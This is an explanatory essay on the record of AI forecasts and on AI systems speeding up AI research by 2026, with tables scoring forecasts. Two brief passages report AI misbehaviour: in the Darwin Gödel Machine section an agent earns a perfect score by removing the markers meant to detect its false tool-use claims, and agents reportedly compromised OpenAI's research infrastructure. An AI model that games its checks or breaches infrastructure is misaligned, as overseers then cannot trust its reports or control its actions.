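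In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied the method to backgammon. His program, TD-Gammon, played against itself. After each move, it adjusted its weights to bring its estimate for the previous position closer to its estimate for the next one. Samuel's program had made the same kind of comparison, but it used a weighted sum of features instead of a neural network. A later version of TD-Gammon, which had played 1.5 million games against itself, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

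In the same decade, ordinary businesses began using machines that learn. Banks adopted neural networks to detect card fraud, and Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T built a network that read the amounts on cheques. It applied the same small filters at every position in the image, so it could recognise a "7" anywhere in it. By 1998 it was reading several million cheques a day. Speech programs learned the probabilities of sounds and word sequences from recordings and text. By about 1994, laboratory programs could transcribe newspaper articles read aloud by people whose voices were not in the training recordings. In 2006 a new version of Dragon's software let customers start dictating without a training session, two years ahead of the date forecast for such a product in Japan's 1991 survey.

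The next large improvement came mainly from scale. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two graphics processors to train a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs. In a contest to name the object in a picture, its five best guesses left out the right name for 15 per cent of pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on features designed by people.

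AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, starting with the rules but no human games. Its deep network suggested promising moves in each position and estimated who would win. A search then explored what might follow those moves, and usually found better ones than the network had first suggested. Training adjusted the network towards the search's choices, which improved the next search. In a 100-game chess match, AlphaZero beat the leading program Stockfish 28 times and drew the rest. An IBM machine had already beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it relied mainly on fast search and human chess knowledge. Simon and Newell's forecast of a computer champion by 1968 was therefore 29 years too early if any machine counts, and 49 years too early if the machine has to teach itself.

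A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Backpropagation adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. To continue an exam answer correctly, the model needs some representation of the subject. As a result, several forecast items came true within about two years. OpenAI trained a model in 2021 to summarise whole novels, section by section. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay in 2022, and GPT-4 did well in 2023 on many exams for American secondary-school pupils. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. The participants took GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a persona, for the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing had predicted 30 per cent by about 2000.

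Since 2024, companies have added reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes several solutions to one problem, and the training program compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If a right solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 are right, the average is 0.25. Each right solution is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. Training makes the steps in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. With this method alone, DeepSeek raised one model's score on a hard American mathematics exam from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, without showing it human solutions during that stage.

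### Machines that stop learning when they go to work

Samuel's program adjusted its weights after every move, whereas the cheque reader did all its learning in the laboratory and then read millions of cheques without changing. The early forecasters did not foresee that the second arrangement would become the usual one. RAND's "individual differences" and the robots that Wylie expected people to train by hand both imply a machine that keeps learning with its owner. Today, companies fix the weights of most large models after training and then run many copies.

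Suppose two firms use the same model to process invoices, and each spends a month correcting the model's mistakes. Unless somebody retrains the model, its weights don't change, so both firms end the month with the same model they started with.

This arrangement saves money, because copying a trained model is much cheaper than training one, and it lets a company test one fixed model before millions of people use it. A network that keeps learning can also lose what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums that involved adding one, and then on sums that involved adding two. While learning the second set, it lost most of the first. Both sets depended on the same weights, and training on the second did nothing to preserve the weight values needed for the first.

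Some systems, such as those that select advertisements, do keep learning in use. People's interests change quickly, and every click supplies a new training example. Engineers at Facebook reported in 2014 that training their model daily instead of weekly reduced its prediction error by about 1 per cent. Such systems have one narrow task and a constant supply of right answers, which a general assistant lacks.

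Language models can also adapt within a conversation. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, a user can define an invented word, give two sentences that use it and get a sensible third. This is still machine learning, but the model's weights do not change, so the definition does not carry over to a new conversation.

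Memory files make some of this last. In September 2025 Anthropic released a tool that lets its Claude models create and edit files they can use in later conversations. In the invoice example, the model could record that one supplier always leaves out the tax number, and read the note the following month. Anthropic reported a 39 per cent improvement on an internal test when it combined this tool with automatically removing old material from the model's working text. Two firms' assistants can now come to behave differently, as RAND's respondents imagined. But their abilities are still those of the fixed model, and a note helps only if the model finds it and applies it correctly. Files work well for written rules, such as one about tax numbers, but not for skills such as reading bad handwriting.

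Continual learning would change a model's weights while preserving its earlier abilities. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite a passage as study notes and then train on them. It then correctly answered 47.0 per cent of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. As it trained on more passages, its performance on earlier ones declined.

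*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) addresses the forgetting with a method that stores knowledge in a large set of memory slots and updates only those that new facts use much more than ordinary text does. After the model had learned a set of new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when training could change all the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. One copy of a model, the teacher, is given a worked example. A second copy attempts the task without the example, and training moves its answers towards those the teacher would give. Because training starts from the model's own answers, its weights need to change less, and one model learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones.

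These experiments show that forgetting can be reduced, but each covers only a few skills or sets of facts. Read strictly, RAND's item requires a computer that learns from its owner for years. Such a computer would have to absorb thousands of lessons, some of them wrong.

### Ten items scored

Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report* analysed 423 forecasts from many fields and found that long-term ones were as likely to put an event too early as too late. By contrast, seven of the ten items below came later than forecast and three came earlier, judged by commercial use or the nearest available date.

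The two most recent forecasts in the table were too cautious, but the choice of items exaggerates the contrast. A forecast for 2030 can be scored in 2026 only if the event came early, because nobody can know yet whether an event that hasn't happened will be late.

The errors are in the same order as the three dates. "Existed" means that laboratories had such a machine before the forecast, and a dash means that the date does not apply or has no firm value. Members of IBM's panel ticked periods, so the forecast date shown for the panel is an estimate, late 1982, within the period 1981–85.

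| Item and exercise | Forecast | Laboratory | Commercial | Widespread | Error in years | Reading used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers with "motivation by education" (RAND, 1964) | 1986 | Existed | 1990 | About 2002 | –, +4, +16 | Loose: the owner can train it |
| The same item | 1986 | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 | +31, +36, +37 | Strict: it acquires goals from teachers, though not from each owner |
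| IQ score above 150 (RAND, 1964) | 1990 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | +33, +33, +33 | Most of the verbal part of one standard test |
| Translator with correct grammar (RAND, 1964) | 1979 or earlier | 2014 | 2016 | About 2017 | At least +35, +37, +38 | Mostly grammatical sentences on any subject |
| Systems that need programs that learn from experience (GUIDE/IBM, 1970) | About 1982 | 1991 | 2019 | – | +9, +37, – | A robot copes with cases nobody showed it: first a van that learned to steer from a human driver, then a warehouse picker |
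| Machine that passes for human in 30 per cent of five-minute tests (Turing, 1950) | About 2000 | 2025 | – | – | +25, –, – | Interrogator questions a person and a machine together; a disputed claim from 2014 would give +14 |
| Dictation from any speaker (Japan, 1991) | 2008 | About 1994 | 2006 | About 2012 | −14, −2, +4 | Large vocabulary and no training session |
| Automatic summaries of books (Japan, 1991) | 2010 | 2021 | 2023 | 2023 | +11, +13, +13 | The program writes its own summary; programs that pick out sentences date from 1958 |
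| Explanation of human memory and learning, with models for computers (Japan, 1991) | 2010 | None by 2026 | – | – | At least +16 | A full explanation, not a partial model |
| School exam for nine-year-olds (Baum and colleagues, 2009) | 2030 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | −7, −7, −7 | Written questions only |
| High-school history essay (AI Impacts, 2016) | 2026 | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | −4, −4, −3 | An essay that would earn a good mark |

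## How far had machines come in improving themselves by the end of 2026?

The forecasts scored so far concern machines that learn or perform well, and none required a machine to improve itself. By late 2026, programs had rewritten their own code and a language model had learned to write better training material for itself, though in each case people decided what counted as better. AI companies also used their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, but no machine had designed its successor alone. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

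### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody could build a practical one, because people can rarely prove in advance that a change will be useful. For example, to prove that a new way of searching files would help it fix more bugs, the program would need a theory of all the bugs it will ever meet.

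The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI presented it in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). It works on coding agents, each made up of a language model and an ordinary program. The program provides the model with tools for reading and editing files, and with instructions for doing a task. An agent improves itself by rewriting this program.

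The process starts with an archive containing one simple agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that scored well and have few offspring. A language model reads the records of the parent's failures and suggests a change, which the parent makes to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Weak agents are worth keeping because a change may only help later. For instance, a record of past attempts is of little use until a later agent consults it.

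After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. The successful changes included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and writing several solutions and choosing the best. The researchers also ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes, so that later agents' greater skill could not help. That version ended with a lower score, which is modest evidence of a recursive effect in which better agents make better changes.

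The language model's weights never changed, so the agents only learned to make better use of the same model. The researchers chose the test and fixed the rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive. In one experiment, they tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false claims.

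NISTEP's panel had considered software that could rewrite itself into a more advanced program, and the Darwin Gödel Machine fits that description if a higher test score counts as "more advanced". Two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole clades (an agent together with its descendants). This comes closer to what an intelligence explosion would need, because such a process depends more on whether an agent's descendants keep improving than on how good the agent itself is.

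### A language model that writes its own lessons

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, SEAL (the system behind the study-notes experiment in *Self-Adapting Language Models*) changes its model's weights. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit" containing new training data and sometimes training settings, such as how large each change to the weights should be.

The model writes several self-edits for each passage. A training program uses each one to update a copy of the model and tests the copy with questions about the passage. It then trains the original model to write more self-edits like those that led to the best answers.

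This practice accounted for just over half of the rise from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent in the study-notes experiment. Notes the model wrote before any practice had already raised its score to 39.7 per cent, and two rounds of practice added the other 7.3 points. The final score was slightly higher than the model achieved with notes written by GPT-4.1, a more capable model. The 7.3 points gained through practice are self-improvement in the stricter sense, because the model had become better at preparing material it could learn from. Two rounds are too few to show whether such gains would grow or fade.

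*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system. SEAL's self-edits can contain only data and settings, which a fixed procedure uses to produce new weights. The researchers also supplied the passages, the questions and the right answers, which influenced what the model learned to write. For example, if they had asked only about dates, it would have learned to write notes full of dates.

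### Faster computing for the next model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves the computing systems used to train AI models. It keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator scores the new versions. The process then repeats with the highest-scoring programs.

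*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among its targets. DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Another program made a matrix calculation used in training Gemini, Google's main language model, 23 per cent faster, and this cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These two figures suggest how much of the training time the calculation had taken. If its share was *f*, then

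*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01,

so *f* was about 5 per cent. A large improvement to one component saved little time overall.

Gemini models proposed the changes, so they helped speed up the training of their own successors. Cutting a 100-day training run to 99 days gives the company a day for other work, but does not by itself produce a more intelligent model. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of this feedback loop took months.

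AlphaEvolve relied on its users to describe the problem, provide a first program and, usually, supply the evaluator that scores the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists who used it for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until it led to valid solutions. Similarly, an engineer who scored scheduling programs only on how full they kept the machines might get one that never ran urgent jobs on time.

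### What the companies measured

Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on how much of their own research AI was doing. The main ones come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June), an index Anthropic introduced in September, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September). The companies chose the measures and collected the data themselves.

| Source | What the company measured | Result | Main limit |
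|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Share of code added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026; low single digits before February 2025 | A trivial line counts as much as an important one |
| Anthropic, June | Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Anthropic, June | Staff estimates of their output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Median of 4 times, from 130 people | Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower |
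| Anthropic, June | How much faster Claude could make a small training program run | About 52 times in April 2026; about 3 times in May 2025 | People set the goal, and the result depends on how slow the first version was |
| Anthropic, September | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August; under 1% in February | Anthropic used its own models to rate the work |
| OpenAI, September | Agents' running time for each day of human work | 3.1 eight-hour days | Running time can include failed or useless work |

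Anthropic used a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no person involved. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes level 4, "leads", as work in which AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and found that none of the work it measured was at level 5.

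OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than before, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown.

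In Anthropic's strongest example of independent research, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor performed worse than a strong model trained on correct answers, and the researchers measured how much of that gap the agents could close. Two people closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. The Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed and tested all the ideas, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

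Scoring is harder when nobody has defined success in advance. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. The models could often suggest a way out of a mistake, but this falls short of choosing research directions better than people do.

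### From faster work to faster progress

None of the figures in the table gives the speed at which models improve. Suppose that writing code takes half of an engineer's week and AI makes it ten times faster. The same work then takes

0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55

of a week, so the engineer is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the limit would be 2. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic said it had already met one example, because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

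Researchers disagree about how much an increase in code shows about research output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to argue that an eightfold increase in code meant coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

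Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample in the report's staff survey and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

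In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a doubling plausible. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

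METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with access to staff and to data on unreleased models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' progress at the old pace in one year, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

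METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called this figure uncertain. By that estimate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the measured rate, and without AI the company would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The figure of 2 is uncertain. METR itself thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index favours tasks that a computer can easily check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

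Models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI's role in research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented such models without AI's help, and one such invention can speed up progress for a year or two.

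Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The assessment is still better evidence than the companies' own figures, because METR saw the data, could disclose that material was missing, and took no payment from Anthropic, according to the same blog post.

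### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

If AI made research twice as fast and then helped no further, ten years' progress would take five years, and progress would then stay at that rate. An intelligence explosion requires acceleration that sustains itself, so each improvement in AI must speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one generation of models took twelve months to develop and that the new generation makes researchers 1.5 times as productive. If the next generation needs twice as much research, it will take

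12 × 2 / 1.5 = 16 months,

and progress will slow down even though AI is helping more than ever. If it needs only 1.2 times as much research, it will take 9.6 months. The same gain in productivity therefore leads to a slowdown in one case and an acceleration in the other, and figures for code or agent hours cannot distinguish between them.

METR's estimate doesn't show that the process was self-reinforcing either, because it compares only two periods. Showing that would require several successive periods in which the pace rose and AI caused the rise. The successive published estimates don't show that research sped up from month to month, because they use different data. Anthropic's estimates rose from at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR then estimated 1.9, and attributed the increase to its inclusion of data from unreleased models.

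Some evidence favours continued acceleration. METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, AI was also not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, so there was still work for it to take over.

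Anthropic argued in June that most progress in AI comes from many small steps of the kind that Claude does well, with major new ideas arriving years apart. If so, research could keep accelerating even while people choose the direction. Anthropic also said it might not, because models might never gain good research judgement from more training data and computing power, and because chip production or new electricity connections might not keep up. Better software can make existing chips more productive, as AlphaEvolve did, but it can't quickly add the factories needed to make more of them.

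Researchers may not be able to tell in advance which of these will happen. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast the course of automated AI research. It also concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand.

### Which parts of Good's scenario have happened?

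Good expected machines to help design better machines, and they now do. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, Gemini has helped shorten its own training, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has improved its own code. Good also expected this to speed up progress. METR's assessment supports that for one company over one year, but its margin of error is wide and much of the evidence is not public.

The ultraintelligent machine has not appeared. Anthropic reported in June that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. No AI system has designed a more capable successor on its own. Nobody has observed successive generations of machines in which each produced a larger or faster improvement than the last, so the intelligence explosion remains a hypothesis. People also continue to make inventions that AI systems need, so Good's "last invention" has not yet been made.

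AI began to speed up AI research while it was still worse than people at important parts of the work. In Good's argument, the ultraintelligent machine came first and the acceleration followed. The argument gave little guidance about the stage in which people and machines share the research and the slowest remaining human task can limit the pace.

His condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how to control it remains untested because no such machine exists. Today's agents already need supervision. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked over 20,000 of the more than a billion decisions its research agents made, or about one in 47,000. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

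## How accurate were the forecasts, and what explains the errors?

Forecasts about computers in general have been fairly accurate. Most predictions made before the mid-1970s about when machine intelligence would arrive were decades too early, while experts in recent surveys have often expected too little progress. The early forecasters misjudged what a machine would need in order to learn, and the later ones underestimated how fast companies would provide it.

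### What the systematic checks found

Japan has the longest record of scoring its own forecasts. Judges mark each item from an old survey as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. An item counts as partly realised if some of its contents have happened, or if it has happened from some points of view but not from others. The Institute for Future Engineering gives the results about twenty years after each of the first five surveys:

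| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

If partly realised forecasts count as successes, the success rate stayed between 64 and 84 per cent. But the share of fully realised forecasts fell with every edition.

The verdict on the fifth survey, held in 1991, depends almost entirely on the partial results. Its panels expected about 80 per cent of the items to happen between 2001 and 2010. If those dates were fifty-per-cent years, at least half of these items should have happened by the end of 2010. That is

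0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40 per cent of the whole list. The judges found only 10 per cent fully realised, which makes the panels look far too optimistic. They found 68 per cent at least partly realised, which makes the same panels look too cautious.

A realisation rate also doesn't account for the forecast dates. An item that a panel forecast for 1985 counts the same whether it happened in 1973 or 1988. And the rates cover every field, so they don't show how well the panels did on computing.

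Measured accuracy depends heavily on the judges, who may be generous to forecasts from their own profession. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), which the same institute published under its Japanese name, 未来工学研究所, describes a stricter procedure for the surveys of the 1990s. After a first judgement, researchers searched public sources for evidence on each item marked as fully or partly realised. They sent experts a questionnaire about items that nobody could judge objectively, then settled the final marks at meetings. This procedure guards against generous marks better than harsh ones, because the researchers did not search for evidence on items first marked as unrealised.

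Richard Albright scored the hundred innovations forecast by Kahn and Wiener in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002). A small panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, meaning that they had arrived by 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright linked the successes to long, steady trends towards cheaper and more capable components.

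That explanation also suggests why success in forecasting computers did not carry over to machine intelligence. Many uses of computers become practical once the machines are cheap enough, so a forecaster who expected prices to keep falling could foresee home terminals without knowing how anyone would design them. RAND's IQ machine, however, needed a method that nobody had in 1964, and price trends could not show when someone would find it.

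### Was AI forecasting as optimistic as its reputation?

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made by individuals since 1950. More than a third of the predictions placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after they were made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and recent predictions were similar to older ones that had already failed.

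If forecasters always say "twenty years", the expected date moves one year later each year. The expected dates for Japan's repeated computing items moved somewhat more slowly, by 3.4 years in about five. A forecaster who says "twenty years" every year will eventually be right, so the newer predictions' resemblance to failed ones is a reason to distrust them but doesn't prove them wrong.

The collection was also narrow. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) grouped 65 forecasts from one version of it according to who made them. About 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), futurists who had met through mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and people whom one interviewer, Alexander Kruel, had questioned in 2011 and 2012 (23). Contractors for a research institute with ties to the same circles had assembled the original list, and they probably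 collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser therefore warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the dates.

He also read histories of the field and traced well-known predictions to their sources. He concluded that the over-optimism was real but occurred mainly from 1956 to 1973, and that later writers had exaggerated some of it. A common example is Herbert Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the same text, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in some kinds of problem solving.

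The most dramatic forecast of self-improvement from the period may not be genuine. In 1970 the American magazine *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting that a machine would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years, then educate itself "with fantastic speed" and reach genius level within months. Minsky denied saying this. A colleague at the laboratory the reporter had visited said that many other quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context, and the article also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

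Irving John Good's optimism is better documented, because he wrote it down himself several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eleven years his central date moved fifteen years later, and his last range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

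Other people at the time were more cautious. In Donald Michie's poll, published in 1973, 27 per cent of the researchers expected adult human intelligence within twenty years, but 42 per cent expected it to take more than fifty. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser thinks most early AI scientists published no date, and that doubters had less reason to publish one than enthusiasts did.

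Forecasts almost stopped after 1973. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computing power. Muehlhauser found that the boom of the early 1980s mostly concerned expert systems, which companies wanted for narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. In 1984, researchers who remembered the earlier disappointment warned that inflated expectations could bring an "AI winter". The field's reputation for constant over-optimism therefore rests largely on one period of less than twenty years.

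### How experts came to expect too little

More recent forecasters have instead underestimated how soon AI systems would do well on tests. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, the median expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. A system from Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

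Forecasts in the institute's 2025 and 2026 surveys had similar errors on programming problems and time horizons. The institute concluded in 2026 that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on such tests.

These results cover only what tests can measure. Companies train models on problems that a computer can grade, so progress should be fastest on those problems. An expert can therefore underestimate progress on tests and still be right about most paid work. Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of forecasts for when AGI will arrive or when every occupation will be automated.

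Still, early optimism and recent pessimism are compatible, because a forecast date depends on both the distance to the goal and the speed of travel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a goal in 1965 is 75 units away and research covers one unit a year until 2010, then 2.5 units a year. The remaining 30 units take twelve years, so the goal arrives in

1965 + 45 + 30/2.5 = 2022.

A forecaster in 1965 who thinks the distance is only 20 units predicts 1985, 37 years too early. A forecaster in 2010 who knows the true distance but assumes the old speed predicts 2040, 18 years too late.

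### Sackman's attack on Delphi

In 1974, ten years after Gordon and Helmer's report, RAND published an attack on the Delphi method they had used, written by one of its own researchers, Harold Sackman. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and argued that their questions were vague, that organisers chose experts carelessly and that the feedback between rounds created an artificial consensus.

He called typical Delphi items inkblots, on which respondents projected their own hopes and stereotypes. One example asked when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. Someone thinking of printed books could answer "the sixteenth century", someone thinking of the telephone "the late nineteenth", and someone thinking of home computer services "the 1980s". He made the same complaint about items on RAND's automation chart, including the widespread use of robot services, and concluded that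 nobody could measure the accuracy of most Delphi forecasts. Asking experts years later whether an item had happened would only compare one opinion with another.

Japan's scoring is open to that objection, although the search for evidence makes it less serious. Sackman went too far in applying the objection to most items. A scorer can choose one reading of "motivation by education", state it and find a date, and a critic can do the same with another reading. But RAND's item on IQ tests needs very little interpretation.

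To test whether expertise mattered, Sackman asked graduate students on a course about computers and society to put two lists of RAND's items, one on automation and one on science, in the order they would happen. In classes of about a dozen, the median correlation between a student's order and the panel's was about 0.70 for both lists (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Sackman wrote that the students had given essentially the same forecasts as the experts.

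They had agreed less closely than that suggests. For a list of *n* items and a rank correlation *r*, the average squared difference in position is

(1 − *r*)(*n*² − 1)/6.

With 25 items and a correlation of 0.70, the mean squared difference in rank is 31.2, so a typical item stood between five and six places from its position on the panel's list. On RAND's chart, the six places between automatic management decisions and the IQ machine covered eleven years. The students could therefore have differed from the panel by about a decade on many items. They also knew about six more years of history than the panel had. Sackman did not claim that this informal exercise proved anything.

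He had better evidence from other people's work. In a Bell Canada study of future home communication services, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave remarkably similar answers. In a 1950 experiment with 26 people, the better-informed half got 56 per cent of their predictions right and the other half 50 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Armstrong and Sotala later found no clear difference between experts and non-experts in predictions about AI.

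Sackman compared consensus in Delphi studies with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People in a dark room watched a fixed point of light, which seems to drift when the eye has nothing to compare it with. They first estimated its apparent movement alone, then aloud in groups of two or three, where their estimates converged within three rounds. Delphi answers also converge in three or four rounds, and Sackman thought that although the questions had no correct answer, respondents likewise treated the median as one.

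Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the questions in that Japanese survey moved the forecast dates later by two or three years for about 20 per cent of the topics. It also narrowed the range of answers by five years for around half of the topics. Feedback can therefore make a panel look surer than it should be. But these shifts are small compared with the errors of thirty years or more in the early forecasts of machine intelligence, so feedback is unlikely to have caused those errors.

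### Dalkey's experiments and other replies

Several years before Sackman's report, Dalkey had tested whether convergence brought a group closer to the truth. He asked students questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Individual answers to one question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After the students had seen the median and quartiles and answered again, the group's median was more accurate for 89 questions, less accurate for 51 and unchanged for 80. If improvement and deterioration had been equally likely, the usual test statistic for the 140 changes,

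(89 − 51)²/140 ≈ 10.3,

would exceed 6.6 less than once in a hundred times. The improvement was therefore probably real, but feedback made the answer worse in more than a third of the cases where it changed anything.

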